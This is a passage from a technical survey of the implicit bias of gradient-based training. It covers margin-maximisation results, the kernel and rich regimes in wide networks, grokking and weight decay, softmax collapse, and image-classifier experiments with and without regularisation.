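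$$f(x) = v_1\max(a_1\cdot x, 0) + v_2\max(a_2\cdot x,0).$$

Suppose that at the start unit 1 is active on both examples, with $v_1 > 0$, and unit 2 is active on neither. The gradient for unit 2 is then zero, so its weights never move, and unit 1 has to fit both examples alone. The two inputs pull $a_1$ in opposite directions horizontally and agree only on the small vertical component. The horizontal part of $a_1$ therefore stays bounded while the vertical part grows. Rescaled to give each example a score of 1, the limit is

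$$a_1 = (0,2),\quad v_1 = 2,\quad a_2 = (0,0),\quad v_2 = 0,$$

with squared norm 8. It is a KKT point, but not even a local minimum. For small $\varepsilon > 0$, the nearby weights

$$a_1 = \left(\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2},\ 2-2\varepsilon\right),\quad v_1 = 2,\quad a_2 = \left(-\sqrt{2\varepsilon},\ 0\right),\quad v_2 = \sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

also give both examples a score of exactly 1, and their squared norm is $8 - 4\varepsilon + \tfrac{17}{4}\varepsilon^2$. Unit 2 now supplies $2\varepsilon$ of the score of $x_2$. The first-order conditions miss this improvement because the contribution of unit 2 is a product of two of its weights, and the derivative of such a product is zero when both weights are zero.

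The best solution gives each example its own unit, whose input weights point in the direction of that example. Its squared norm is $16/\sqrt{17} \approx 3.88$, so the best normalised margin is 0.258, compared with 0.125 at the end of the run described above. Gradient flow reaches the best solution if each unit starts out active on a different example and both output weights are positive. Moving the inputs to $(\pm1, 0.01)$ makes the margin of the bad solution one-fiftieth of the best. Vardi and colleagues note that the ratio of the best margin to the bad one has no upper limit.

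They also note that the bad start has a positive probability under standard random initialisation. With Gaussian weights and these inputs, the probability is about 0.6%, counting both ways of assigning the roles to the two units. The failure requires every hidden unit to start in one of two narrow cones, so it becomes rare in a wider network.

With a small penalty, the explicit route can end at the same poor solution as the implicit one. In this example, the gradient of the loss with respect to unit 2's weights is still zero, so weight decay shrinks them towards zero without changing their direction, and the unit never becomes active. The penalised risk has better minimisers, as the theorem of Wei and colleagues implies, but gradient flow from this start doesn't reach them.

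Training can also miss the smallest-norm solution when every unit is in use. In another example of Vardi and colleagues, four positive examples lie at $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm1)$, and each of four units starts out pointing exactly at a different one. The units keep these directions, so each fits only one example, and the limit has squared norm 8. Two units pointing along $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ could each fit two examples, with a total squared norm of $4\sqrt2 \approx 5.66$.

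Whether the limit is a true optimum depends on the architecture and sometimes on properties of the limit itself:

| Network | What Vardi and colleagues prove about the limit |
|---|---|
| Fully connected linear, any depth | Global optimum |
| Two-layer linear, no shared weights | Global optimum if no hidden unit's weights vanish in the limit; otherwise possibly not even local |
| Two-layer ReLU, no shared weights | Local optimum if every hidden unit has a non-zero input on every training example; otherwise possibly not even local |
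| Two-layer convolutional, linear or ReLU | Possibly not even local |
| Diagonal, three or more layers | Possibly not even local |

The first row builds on a result of Ji and Telgarsky. In a deep linear network, gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared norms of successive layers constant, so the ratio of their norms approaches one as the layers grow. Each weight matrix also approaches rank one and aligns with its neighbours, and the product of the layers converges to the maximum $\ell_2$-margin direction. Balanced, aligned layers produce a given product with the smallest parameter norm, so the weights are optimal as well.

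For non-linear networks the positive results are weaker. The local optimum in the third row need not be global, and one can't check the row's condition before training. Ji and Telgarsky prove a global result for two-layer networks with squared ReLU units and fixed output signs. Suppose that at some time every possible direction is within $\epsilon$ of a unit of each sign, and every unit is within $\epsilon$ of its final direction. Then the limiting margin is at most $4\epsilon$ below the best achievable at any width. Covering all directions this finely takes a number of units exponential in the input dimension.

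### The squared loss and a single ReLU neuron

With an exponential-tailed loss, the maximum-margin problem gives a fixed set of candidates for the limit, and the starting weights affect which one training reaches. With the squared loss, gradient flow on linear and diagonal networks converges to the perfect fit that minimises a known function, either the distance from the start or the penalty $Q_\alpha$. However, Vardi and Shamir showed in 2021 that no such function of the weights exists even for a single ReLU neuron, $f(x) = \max(w\cdot x, 0)$.

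Two training examples illustrate the difficulty. A ReLU neuron starts with weights $w = (1,2)$ and trains on $(1,0)$ with target 4 and $(-1,1)$ with target 0. The perfect fits are the weights with $w_1 = 4$ and $w_2 \leq 4$. The second example has an initial score of 1, so it moves the weights along $(1,-1)$ until its score reaches zero. The neuron then switches off on that example, and only the first example still changes the weights. Gradient flow ends at about $(4, 1.87)$.

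Multiplying the second input by 10 leaves the set of perfect fits unchanged, but the second example now moves the weights much faster while it is active, and the flow ends at about $(4, 1.53)$. A penalty with a unique minimiser among the perfect fits would give the same solution in both cases. So would gradient flow in a linear model, because rescaling an example together with its target changes the speed of training but not the limit. In the ReLU neuron, the limit depends on how far each example moves the weights before it switches off.

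### Biases, skip connections and smooth activations

When Vardi surveyed the field in 2022, the implicit regularisation of non-homogeneous networks such as ResNets was still poorly understood. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou et al., 2025) extends the theory to networks that are almost homogeneous. A homogeneous network of degree $D$ satisfies $w\cdot\nabla f = Df$ exactly. An almost homogeneous network satisfies it up to an error that grows no faster than $\|w\|^{D-1}$, with similar limits on the size of its output and gradient.

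The unit with an output bias, $f = v\max(a\cdot x,0) + b$, shows how the proof changes. For this network $w\cdot\nabla f = 2f - b$, and $|b|$ is at most $\|w\|$. The first step of Lyu and Li's argument therefore loses a term:

$$w\cdot\frac{dw}{dt} \;\geq\; S\,\big(2\ln(1/S) - \|w\|\big).$$

Following the other steps as before, one finds that

$$\frac{\ln(1/S) - \|w\|}{\|w\|^2}$$

never decreases, as long as it is positive to begin with. The loss must therefore fall below $e^{-\|w\|}$ at some point, where the homogeneous theory only asked for a loss below 1. Cai and colleagues call this strong separability. It is a demanding condition early in training. With a normalised margin of 0.125, the weights must be longer than 8 and every signed score must exceed 8.

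Strong separability also limits which networks the theorem covers. If the smallest score exceeds $\|w\|$, removing the bias cannot change how the network classifies any training point. The highest-degree part of the network must therefore fit the training data on its own, so the theorem excludes networks that need their output bias to fit the data. This agrees with an earlier result that Vardi mentions, which suggests that training may discard the lowest-degree networks in a sum of homogeneous networks of different degrees.

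Under these two conditions, Cai and colleagues prove that a modified margin rises, that the weights grow at the same rate as in a homogeneous network of degree $D$, and that their direction converges. The result applies to ResNets and DenseNets without batch normalisation, and to networks with smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU. Earlier extensions covered only special cases, such as networks that are homogeneous in some of their weights while the rest stay fixed.

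The result about KKT points needs more. The limit satisfies the KKT conditions of a maximum-margin problem for the leading part of the network,

$$f_H(x;w) = \lim_{r\to\infty}\frac{f(x;rw)}{r^D},$$

but only if the network's gradient is continuous and close enough to that of $f_H$, which makes $f_H$ continuously differentiable too. This excludes ReLU networks, and also GELU networks, because a GELU looks like a ReLU once its input is large, and the leading part is then an ordinary ReLU network. Squared versions of these activations can meet the condition. Lyu and Li's KKT theorem does cover homogeneous ReLU networks, so the extension to non-homogeneous ones is incomplete for the most common activations.

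Cai and colleagues allow gradient descent steps of any size $\eta$, provided the loss first falls below a multiple of $1/\eta$ and the network's second derivatives are not too large. They also show that if the leading part of a network can separate the data, some weights satisfy strong separability, though training is not guaranteed to find them. They prove that training does find them in one case, a two-layer leaky-ReLU network with skip connections, started from zero on symmetric, linearly separable data.

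The theory does not cover normalisation layers or softmax attention. Their outputs stay bounded however large their inputs become, so they behave like layers of degree zero, and the definition requires a degree of at least one. The theory covers linear attention and ReLU attention, but not standard transformers or standard ResNets, which use batch normalisation.

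## Wide networks: a kernel solution early, a different solution late

A wide network with a trained hidden layer often behaves at first like a linear classifier with fixed features, then adapts its features to the data and moves toward a different solution. The network can fit the training set perfectly in both stages and still have very different test errors.

### The neural tangent kernel

In the kernel regime, training fits a linear model whose features are the gradients at the starting weights $w_0$:

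$$f(x;w) \approx f(x;w_0) + \nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot(w - w_0).$$

In a very wide network, or one with large starting weights, small changes to all the weights add up to a large change in the output, so training can fit the data before the approximation fails. If the starting output is zero, gradient descent then gives a score of the form

$$\sum_i \beta_i K(x_i, x), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';w_0).$$

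The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the score of another. For a hidden unit $v\max(a\cdot x,0)$, the features are the unit's output and, where the unit is active, the vector $vx$. As the width goes to infinity, $K$ becomes a deterministic average over the random starting weights. Under an exponential-tailed loss, training moves toward the maximum $\ell_2$ margin in these features for as long as the linear approximation holds.

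### Data that a kernel learns slowly

Wei and colleagues construct a problem on which fixed features are a serious handicap. The first two entries of an input are $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$ if the label is positive, and $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$ if it is negative, with all four cases equally likely. The other $d-2$ entries are random signs unrelated to the label. Four hidden units are enough to classify every input correctly:

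$$f(x) = \max(x_1,0) + \max(-x_1,0) - \max(x_2,0) - \max(-x_2,0) = |x_1| - |x_2|.$$

Every signed score is 1 and the squared norm of the weights is 8, so the normalised margin is $1/8$ however many noise entries there are. With a weak enough penalty, the global minimiser of the penalised risk has a margin close to this or better. The inputs have length $\sqrt{d-1}$, so the margin bound on the test error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, and the network needs a number of examples proportional to $d$.

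A kernel classifier needs on the order of $d^2$ examples. Wei and colleagues prove that with fewer examples, every choice of the coefficients $\beta_i$ almost certainly leaves a constant error rate. The result holds for any relative scale of the two layers' initial weights.

A rough calculation shows where $d^2$ comes from. The random starting weights have no preferred direction and all inputs have the same length, so $K(x,x')$ depends only on $x\cdot x'$. Split this product into $s + N$, where $s$ comes from the first two entries and $N$ from the noise. Two inputs of the same class have $s = \pm1$, with either sign equally likely, and two inputs of different classes have $s = 0$. The label therefore shows up in $s^2$ but not in $s$, and the simplest part of the kernel that contains it is

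$$(x\cdot x')^2 = s^2 + 2sN + N^2.$$

The useful term is at most 1, while $N^2$ fluctuates by about $\sqrt2\,d$. Averaging over $n$ examples reduces the fluctuation to the order of $d/\sqrt n$, which falls to the size of the useful term only when $n$ is of order $d^2$. With 1,000 inputs, the kernel therefore needs on the order of a million examples, whereas the network needs thousands. Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to how the kernel uses features. It spreads its weight over infinitely many random units, and concentrating that weight on the four informative ones would take a very large norm.

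The theorem compares the best penalised network with a kernel classifier, so it doesn't show that the penalty is necessary. An unpenalised network can also leave the kernel regime if training continues. In the paper's experiments, Wei and colleagues generated labels from a random network with six hidden units and 20 inputs, then compared trained two-layer networks with a kernel method based on random ReLU features. The trained networks had clearly lower test error as the sample grew, in both classification and regression. Their penalty was only $\lambda = 10^{-8}$. At a step size of 0.1, which the paper uses for its other synthetic data, this would shrink the weights by 0.004% over the 20,000 steps, so the advantage must have come almost entirely from training the hidden layer rather than from the penalty.

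### The maximum margin of an infinitely wide network

To see what a trained hidden layer changes, write a two-layer network as

$$f(x) = \sum_j c_j\max(\theta_j\cdot x, 0),$$

where each $\theta_j$ has length 1. The balancing of layers described earlier turns a preference for small weights into an $\ell_1$ preference over all possible hidden units. The smallest value of $\sum_j |c_j|$ that can represent $f$ is called its variation norm.

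Now suppose that $m$ directions $\theta_j$ are random and fixed, and gradient descent trains only the $c_j$. The relevant norm is then Euclidean. It is $\sqrt{m\sum_j c_j^2}$ when scaled to have a limit for large $m$, and this is the norm of a kernel method. A function consisting of one hidden unit has variation norm 1 at any width, but its kernel norm is $\sqrt m$ if the unit is among the $m$ fixed ones and no combination of the others can replace it. Selecting a few features therefore gives a small variation norm but a very large kernel norm. Wang (2026), in *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules*, makes the same comparison for classifiers that assign medical treatments, and notes that kernel fits are often smoother while fully trained networks can adapt more locally.

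Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, prove that training both layers can reach the maximum margin in the variation norm without any penalty. They study gradient flow on an exponential-tailed loss in the limit of infinite width, where the network is a distribution over hidden units. At initialisation, these units point in every direction.

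The growth of a single unit shows why the limit is a global optimum. Let $p_i$ be the share of example $i$ in the gradient of the loss, and let $\phi(\theta, x)$ be the output of a unit whose weights, from both layers together, form the unit vector $\theta$. Chizat and Bach follow the flow on the logarithm of the risk, which traces the same path at a different speed. On that clock, a unit with weights $w$ in direction $\theta$ satisfies

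$$\frac{d\|w\|^2}{dt} = 4\,g(\theta)\,\|w\|^2, \qquad g(\theta) = \sum_i p_i\, y_i\, \phi(\theta, x_i).$$

Units therefore grow exponentially, and those with the largest $g$ eventually outweigh all others. Meanwhile the shares $p_i$ concentrate on the examples with the smallest signed scores. If both processes converge, the network uses only the directions that most increase those scores, which is the optimality condition for the maximum margin. The starting distribution has to cover every direction because only units that are present can outgrow the others. If all units start with identical weights, they stay identical, and the limit is usually not optimal.

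To prove the theorem, Chizat and Bach assume that the distribution of directions, weighted by squared length, converges and that the shares $p_i$ converge. They leave the proof of both as an open problem. Ji and Telgarsky prove directional convergence only for networks of finite width. The theorem also requires differentiable units, such as squared ReLUs. For ordinary ReLUs, Chizat and Bach prove a version for a continuous distribution of training inputs, under a further assumption that they call arguably too strong. Neither version gives the number of units or the amount of time a real network needs.

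If only the output layer is trained, the model is linear in its trained weights, and gradient descent tends to the maximum-margin solution in the kernel norm. Chizat and Bach prove that with suitable step sizes the shortfall in the margin is at most of order $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ steps. They also bound the test error of both solutions. When the classes are well separated after projection onto $r$ dimensions, the bound for the variation norm depends on the input's dimension $d$ only through the lengths of the inputs. It contains the ratio of the inputs' length to the distance between the classes, raised to a power of roughly $(r+3)/2$. In the kernel bound, the exponent has $d$ in place of $r$. For $r = 2$ and $d = 15$ the exponents are about 2.5 and 9, though upper bounds alone can't prove that the kernel solution does worse.

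Their experiments used 1,000 ReLU units. Each input's first two coordinates fell in one of nine small discs on a grid, and the remaining coordinates were noise. Each disc had a random label. Training both layers gave lower test error than training only the output layer, both with $d$ fixed at 15 as the sample grew and with 256 examples as $d$ grew. In two dimensions, the fully trained networks drew boundaries made of straight pieces, as expected from a few ReLU units, while the kernel boundaries were smooth.

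In another run, Chizat and Bach drew the starting weights with a standard deviation of 40 and used a small initial step size. The classifier first approached the maximum margin of the tangent kernel and later moved to the maximum margin in the variation norm, though the objective did not change.

### Grokking

If the kernel solution predicts badly and the later one predicts well, test accuracy can rise long after training accuracy is perfect. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this delayed improvement "grokking". They trained a small transformer to complete tables of operations such as division modulo 97. They represented each number as a symbol that gave no information about its value, so the network had to learn the table's structure from the training entries.

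With half of the division table as training data, training accuracy was close to perfect before 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy improved little until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only close to a million. The validation loss rose between about 100 and 100,000 steps before it fell again, so stopping at its first minimum would have missed the improvement in accuracy. The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. For products of permutations of five objects, when 25–30% of the table was used for training, removing another 1% of the table from the training set increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%.

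Power and colleagues found that, within a budget of 100,000 steps, weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. Decay towards the starting weights also helped, though less than decay towards zero. They concluded that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit. Their best-known run, on division, used the Adam optimiser without weight decay. An explicit penalty therefore affects whether and when grokking occurs, but isn't required for it.

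### How weight decay sets the delay

Lyu and colleagues prove that the switch they found in the diagonal network also happens in a broad class of homogeneous networks. The starting weights are now $\alpha\bar w$, where $\bar w$ is fixed and $\alpha$ is large, and the switch again happens around time $\frac1\lambda\log\alpha$ for decay rate $\lambda$. The network must be smooth and start with zero output, and its initial gradient features must separate the training data. Shortly before the switch, the classifier is close to the maximum-margin classifier of the tangent kernel. Shortly after it, the direction of the weights comes close to a KKT point of the smallest-norm problem for the network itself.

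Standard analyses of the tangent kernel assume that the weights hardly move. Here decay shrinks them a great deal, but at first their direction barely changes. Write the weights as $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}(\bar w + \delta)$ with a small $\delta$. For a network of degree $L$, the output is then approximately

$$f(x;w) \approx (\alpha e^{-\lambda t})^L\; \nabla f(x;\bar w)\cdot\delta.$$

The larger the factor in front, the less the direction must move to fit the data. For $L = 2$ and $\alpha = 100$, the factor starts at 10,000, so a $\delta$ of order $10^{-4}$ can produce scores of order 1. Halfway to time $\frac1\lambda\log\alpha$, the factor is 100 and $\delta$ must be of order $10^{-2}$. At time $\frac1\lambda\log\alpha$, the factor is 1, so the direction must change substantially and the linear approximation fails. The required movement grows exponentially in $t$, which makes the switch abrupt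 even though the weights shrink steadily.

For regression, Lyu and colleagues illustrate the switch with a multiplication table for the numbers 0 to 96, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They fit the observed entries by a matrix $UU^\top - VV^\top$, starting from multiples of the identity. In the kernel regime, each entry shares weights only with its mirror image across the diagonal, so the solution fits the observed entries and fills in the rest with zeros. The later solution tends to have a small sum of absolute eigenvalues, which favours simple matrices such as a multiplication table. With 5% of the entries, gradient descent fitted the training data in about 10 steps, and the test loss fell sharply after about a million. They used $\alpha = 10$, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ and a step size of 0.1, for which the formula $\frac1\lambda\log\alpha$ gives 230,000 steps, the right order of magnitude.

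They also trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97. Larger starting weights and weaker decay both delayed the rise in test accuracy, as the formula predicts. Decay that was too strong eventually made training accuracy collapse. The theorem doesn't cover this network, since ReLUs are not smooth. The theorem also doesn't imply that the later solution predicts better, and in the diagonal network it sometimes predicted worse.

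*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives a similar formula from the lengths of the weights before and after generalisation. For stochastic gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the delay in steps is of order

$$\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\log\frac{\|w_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|w_{\text{post}}\|^2},$$

where $w_{\text{mem}}$ are the weights that have memorised the training set and $w_{\text{post}}$ those that generalise. In 293 runs on modular arithmetic and on sparse parity, where the label depends on a few bits of a long string, the delay was close to inversely proportional to the decay rate ($R^2 = 0.97$) and to the step size ($R^2 = 0.92$). The logarithm of the norm ratio also correlated strongly with the delay ($r = 0.91$). These results support weight decay as the clock in runs that use it. For stochastic gradient descent with $\lambda = 0$ the formula gives an infinite delay,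 so it can't explain grokking without decay.

### Without weight decay

Even without weight decay, an exponential-tailed loss pushes a homogeneous network towards a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem. The network should therefore eventually leave the kernel solution, but far more slowly than with decay. Lyu and colleagues repeated the addition experiment without decay, increasing the step size as the loss fell. Test accuracy rose from about 0 to 100% between gradient-flow times $t = 10^{100}$ and $t = 10^{10{,}000}$.

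| Task and training | Weight decay | Training set fitted | Test accuracy rises or test loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division mod 97, transformer, Adam (Power and colleagues) | None | Before $10^3$ steps | Accuracy near 100% close to $10^6$ steps |
| Addition mod 97, two-layer ReLU network, gradient descent (Lyu and colleagues) | $10^{-4}$ | $10^6$ steps | Accuracy jumps at about $10^7$ steps |
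| The same network, enlarged steps | None | Early | Between $t = 10^{100}$ and $10^{10{,}000}$ |
| Multiplication table, gradient descent (Lyu and colleagues) | $10^{-4}$ | About 10 steps | Loss falls after about $10^6$ steps |

The first and third rows both lack weight decay, but the first counts Adam steps and the third measures gradient-flow time. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so its steps don't shrink in proportion to the gradient. A million such steps can cover a distance that would take gradient flow an astronomical time. The noise from random batches may also have helped in the first row. Lyu and colleagues describe an earlier result in which adding noise to the labels during training, without decay, moves a diagonal network from a perfect fit that predicts badly to one that predicts well. The noise does this by favouring fits where the loss is less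 sharply curved.

### When the arithmetic stops training

On smaller datasets, networks without weight decay often never generalise. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to rounding. In single precision, adding a number below about $6\times10^{-8}$ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. Once the correct class's score exceeds every other score by roughly 17, the computed cross-entropy loss, $\log(1 + \sum_{k\neq y}e^{f_k - f_y})$, is therefore exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the correct class. In double precision, the gap must be roughly 37. The paper calls this failure softmax collapse, after the function that converts scores into probabilities.

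They trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. When the training set was large enough for test accuracy to start rising, the rise stopped once many examples had collapsed, and it stopped earlier in single than in double precision. When the networks were trained on 40% of the addition table, collapse came before any improvement in test accuracy. Setting the correct class's gradient to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way, which is good evidence that the rounding is a cause.

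Higher precision postponed the problem but did not solve it at 40%. Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that equals $x+1$ for positive $x$ and $1/(1-x)$ for negative $x$. With this replacement, called StableMax, the networks generalised without weight decay. But besides avoiding the rounding problem, StableMax changes how the loss falls. If the correct score is $z$ and the others are $-z$, the loss falls like $1/z^2$ instead of exponentially. In linear classifiers, a loss with a polynomial tail leads to a different limiting direction from the maximum margin. The result therefore shows that softmax collapse is avoidable, but not that training with softmax cross-entropy would have reached the same solution in exact arithmetic.

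The scores become so large because, after the network fits the data, scaling up the weights is an easy way to lower the loss. Prieto and colleagues found that the updates became strongly aligned with the weights themselves, with a cosine of up to 0.9 in output layers. Growth in this direction changes no prediction in a homogeneous network. They remove it by using only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the weights:

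$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left(I - \frac{w_tw_t^\top}{\|w_t\|^2}\right)\nabla L(w_t).$$

With this update, a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without a long delay between fitting the training data and generalising. One likely reason for the speed is that the weights no longer grow. Growing weights change direction more slowly, as in logistic regression.

Prieto and colleagues describe their method as grokking without regularisation, and its objective contains no penalty. For small steps, however, the update keeps $\|w\|$ constant, so the method is gradient descent on the training risk at a fixed norm and still constrains the size of the weights. Weight decay also opposes growth in the norm, but balances it only after the weights have grown. Prieto and colleagues use this to explain why grokking is still delayed under weight decay.

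Under the squared loss, larger scores overshoot their targets, so scaling up the weights stops reducing the loss. This fits reports of shallow networks that grok under the squared loss without regularisation. But networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings, and rounding does not obviously explain why. In another experiment, replacing the long one-hot input vectors with random binary vectors of length 14 removed the delay, even without weight decay. The delay thus depends on how easily the network can memorise its inputs as well as on the task.

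*Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of softmax collapse. In absorption, the kind described above, the other classes' exponentials are too small to change the sum. In underflow, they round to zero, which requires a lead of about 104 in single precision. The wrong classes still receive tiny gradients after absorption but none after underflow.

### Is the norm the cause?

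*Omnigrok* (2022) attributes grokking to a mismatch between the training and test losses as functions of the weight norm. Networks generalise well in a certain range of norms, and large starting weights take a long time to shrink into it. The paper also reports grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, though the setup is slightly non-standard and the effect is weaker than on arithmetic.

Lyu and colleagues object that a homogeneous network can represent the same classifiers at every norm, so the norm by itself can't determine test accuracy. The StableMax runs are further evidence against a fixed range of norms, because those networks generalised while their norm rose substantially. Neither point rules out an explanation based on margins. A classifier's weights and normalised margin can grow together, as they do under gradient descent without a penalty. On that explanation, test accuracy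 depends on how much norm a solution needs for a given margin, not on how large its weights are.

Varma and co-authors propose a related hypothesis, that the network learns two solutions at different speeds and weight decay gradually favours the slower one, which generalises and needs less norm for the same scores. This agrees with the theorem about the late phase, but Lyu and colleagues point out that the hypothesis lacks a mathematical analysis of training. Kumar and co-authors explain grokking by the change from the kernel to the rich regime, and found that scaling the output and changing how well the initial kernel suits the task both alter the delay.

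Other accounts of grokking concern the representation or the optimiser. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks the spectral entropy of the representation, which measures how evenly its variation is spread over directions. In 30 runs with matched norms, a fall in this entropy was the closer signal of coming generalisation. The entropy is therefore a useful predictor, but it may not cause generalisation, and the paper presents its account as complementary to the change of regime. Thilak and co-authors link grokking under adaptive optimisers to repeated oscillations in the last layer's norm. Prieto and colleagues suggest that these oscillations may keep collapse from becoming complete, which could explain some of the runs that grok without decay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) cites a result in which amplifying the slowly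 varying part of the gradient sped up grokking more than 50-fold.

Recent work also weakens the link between delayed generalisation and the Euclidean norm in particular. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) analyses how weight decay sets the timing, but notes a 2025 finding that penalties favouring sparse or low-rank solutions also delay generalisation. In a model studied in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), generalisation can be delayed without weight decay. Regularisation can change the length of the delay in that model and determines whether it can ever reach a given test error.

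## Image classifiers trained with and without weight decay

The grokking experiments used small artificial tasks, on which weight decay could determine whether a network generalised within a reasonable time. Ordinary image classifiers usually generalise as soon as they fit the training set, and removing weight decay often lowers their accuracy by only a few percentage points. Two sets of experiments drew attention to this and raised the question of what keeps such networks from overfitting if an explicit penalty doesn't.

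### Wider networks and random labels

For *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained two-layer ReLU networks of increasing width on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the images reduced to 100 pixels. They used no penalty and trained until the loss was zero. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training set. The test error kept falling as they added units beyond that, whereas it should have risen if the number of weights controlled overfitting.

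Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether wider networks have lower test error only because they approximate the true labels better. They trained a small network on all the data and replaced every label with that network's prediction, so any wider network could represent the new labels exactly. The test error still fell with width, even after they randomised 5% of these labels. On the original labels, a tuned amount of weight decay improved the test error slightly but did not change the trend.

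They suggested that training implicitly favours solutions with a small norm, and that wider networks allow smaller norms. A method that used the whole training set at each step gave almost identical results, so random batches were not essential. Their loss was a slight variant of cross-entropy that was exactly zero once the correct class's score led every other by 13. Training therefore stopped at finite weights, as with the hinge loss, so the maximum-margin theorems don't apply to these runs.

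Zhang, Bengio and colleagues then tested how much standard networks can memorise. Their construction with $2n+d$ weights shows that a network can fit any labels, but not that training would produce such a fit. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained without changing the step size or other settings. Each network reached at least 99.3% training accuracy, with test accuracy near the 10% expected from guessing. The networks could also fit images made of noise. On ImageNet, an Inception network fitted 95% of more than a million random labels.

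With the true labels, the same architectures predicted well even without explicit regularisers:

| Data and network | Random cropping or other augmentation | Test accuracy with weight decay | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | Yes | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | No | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10, small Inception without batch normalisation | No | 83.0% | 82.0% |
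| CIFAR-10, small AlexNet | Yes | 81.2% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10, small AlexNet | No | 77.4% | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, three hidden layers | No | 53.4% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | No | 67.2% | 59.8% |

On CIFAR-10, weight decay changed accuracy by less than two points, while replacing the fully connected network with Inception added more than 30. On ImageNet, weight decay added 7.4 points, and augmentation, dropout and weight decay together raised accuracy from 59.8% to 77.8%. Stopping the unregularised ImageNet run at its best point would have given 63.2%, but Zhang, Bengio and colleagues saw no potential gain from early stopping on CIFAR-10. They concluded that explicit regularisation can help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

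*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses random labels to argue that the simplicity of the function class as a whole can't explain the networks' accuracy on the true labels. If training could reach only a simple class of functions, training and test error would be close for any labels, so training error on random labels would be high. But the networks fitted random labels almost perfectly. The particular fit that training finds could still explain the accuracy, because fitting random labels may require a larger norm or leave a smaller margin.

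The experiments also don't show that gradient descent is the main source of the preference for good fits. The large differences between architectures suggest that much of this preference comes from the architecture itself. Weight decay did affect memorisation in at least one case, since AlexNet failed to converge on random labels when weight decay was on.

Small norm alone doesn't fully explain low test error either. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues computed the smallest-norm kernel fit to MNIST and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with wavelets halved the error, although the norm rose from about 220 to 390. This is evidence against using the norm to compare models with different features, but it doesn't rule out choosing the smallest-norm fit within one model. Even within one model, a penalty can help. On CIFAR-10 with random convolutional features, it reduced the test error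 from 17% to 15%.

### When the output ignores the scale of the weights

Most modern image classifiers contain normalisation layers. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of a unit's input over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by $c > 0$ multiplies both the input and its standard deviation by $c$, so the output stays the same.

If multiplying all the weights $w$ by any $c > 0$ leaves the classifier's outputs unchanged, then the empirical risk satisfies $L(cw) = L(w)$. Shrinking the weights then lowers the penalty without changing the empirical risk, so the penalised risk has no minimiser and the penalty favours no function over another. Van Laarhoven (2017) pointed this out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* and argued that the penalty acts through the step size instead.

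Differentiating $L(cw) = L(w)$ gives two facts. The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, and it is $c$ times smaller at $cw$ than at $w$. To first order, a gradient step therefore changes the direction $u = w/\|w\|$ by

$$u_{t+1} \approx u_t - \frac{\eta}{\|w_t\|^2}\,\nabla L(u_t).$$

The effective step size is $\eta/\|w\|^2$, so shrinking the weights from length 5 to length 0.5 has the same effect on the direction as making the step 100 times larger.

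Without weight decay, every step lengthens the weights, because it adds a perpendicular vector. The effective step size can then only fall if $\eta$ is constant. Weight decay counteracts the growth. Suppose that the gradient at unit length has a roughly constant size $G$. The growth and the shrinkage balance when

$$\|w\|^4 = \frac{\eta G^2}{4\lambda}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2} = \frac{2\sqrt{\eta\lambda}}{G}.$$

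Each step then turns the weights by about $2\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$ radians. For $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 2.5\times10^{-4}$, the turn is 0.01 radians, or about half a degree. Without decay, the turn per step falls as $1/\sqrt{2t}$ after $t$ steps, whatever the value of $\eta$. It reaches 0.01 radians after 5,000 steps and 0.001 after 500,000. Weight decay therefore keeps a normalised network changing when it would otherwise slow down.

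Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, measured how much this matters. Their test accuracies with stochastic gradient descent were:

| Data and set-up | VGG16 without decay | VGG16 with decay | ResNet32 without decay | ResNet32 with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no batch normalisation | 83.2% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, batch normalisation | 87.0% | 88.9% | 86.1% | 90.7% |
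| CIFAR-10, batch normalisation and augmentation | 91.7% | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-100, batch normalisation and augmentation | 68.4% | 73.3% | 73.6% | 77.7% |

In ResNet32 without augmentation, weight decay added 4.5 points with batch normalisation and only 1.2 without it, even though the penalty could hardly restrict the function computed by the batch-normalised network.

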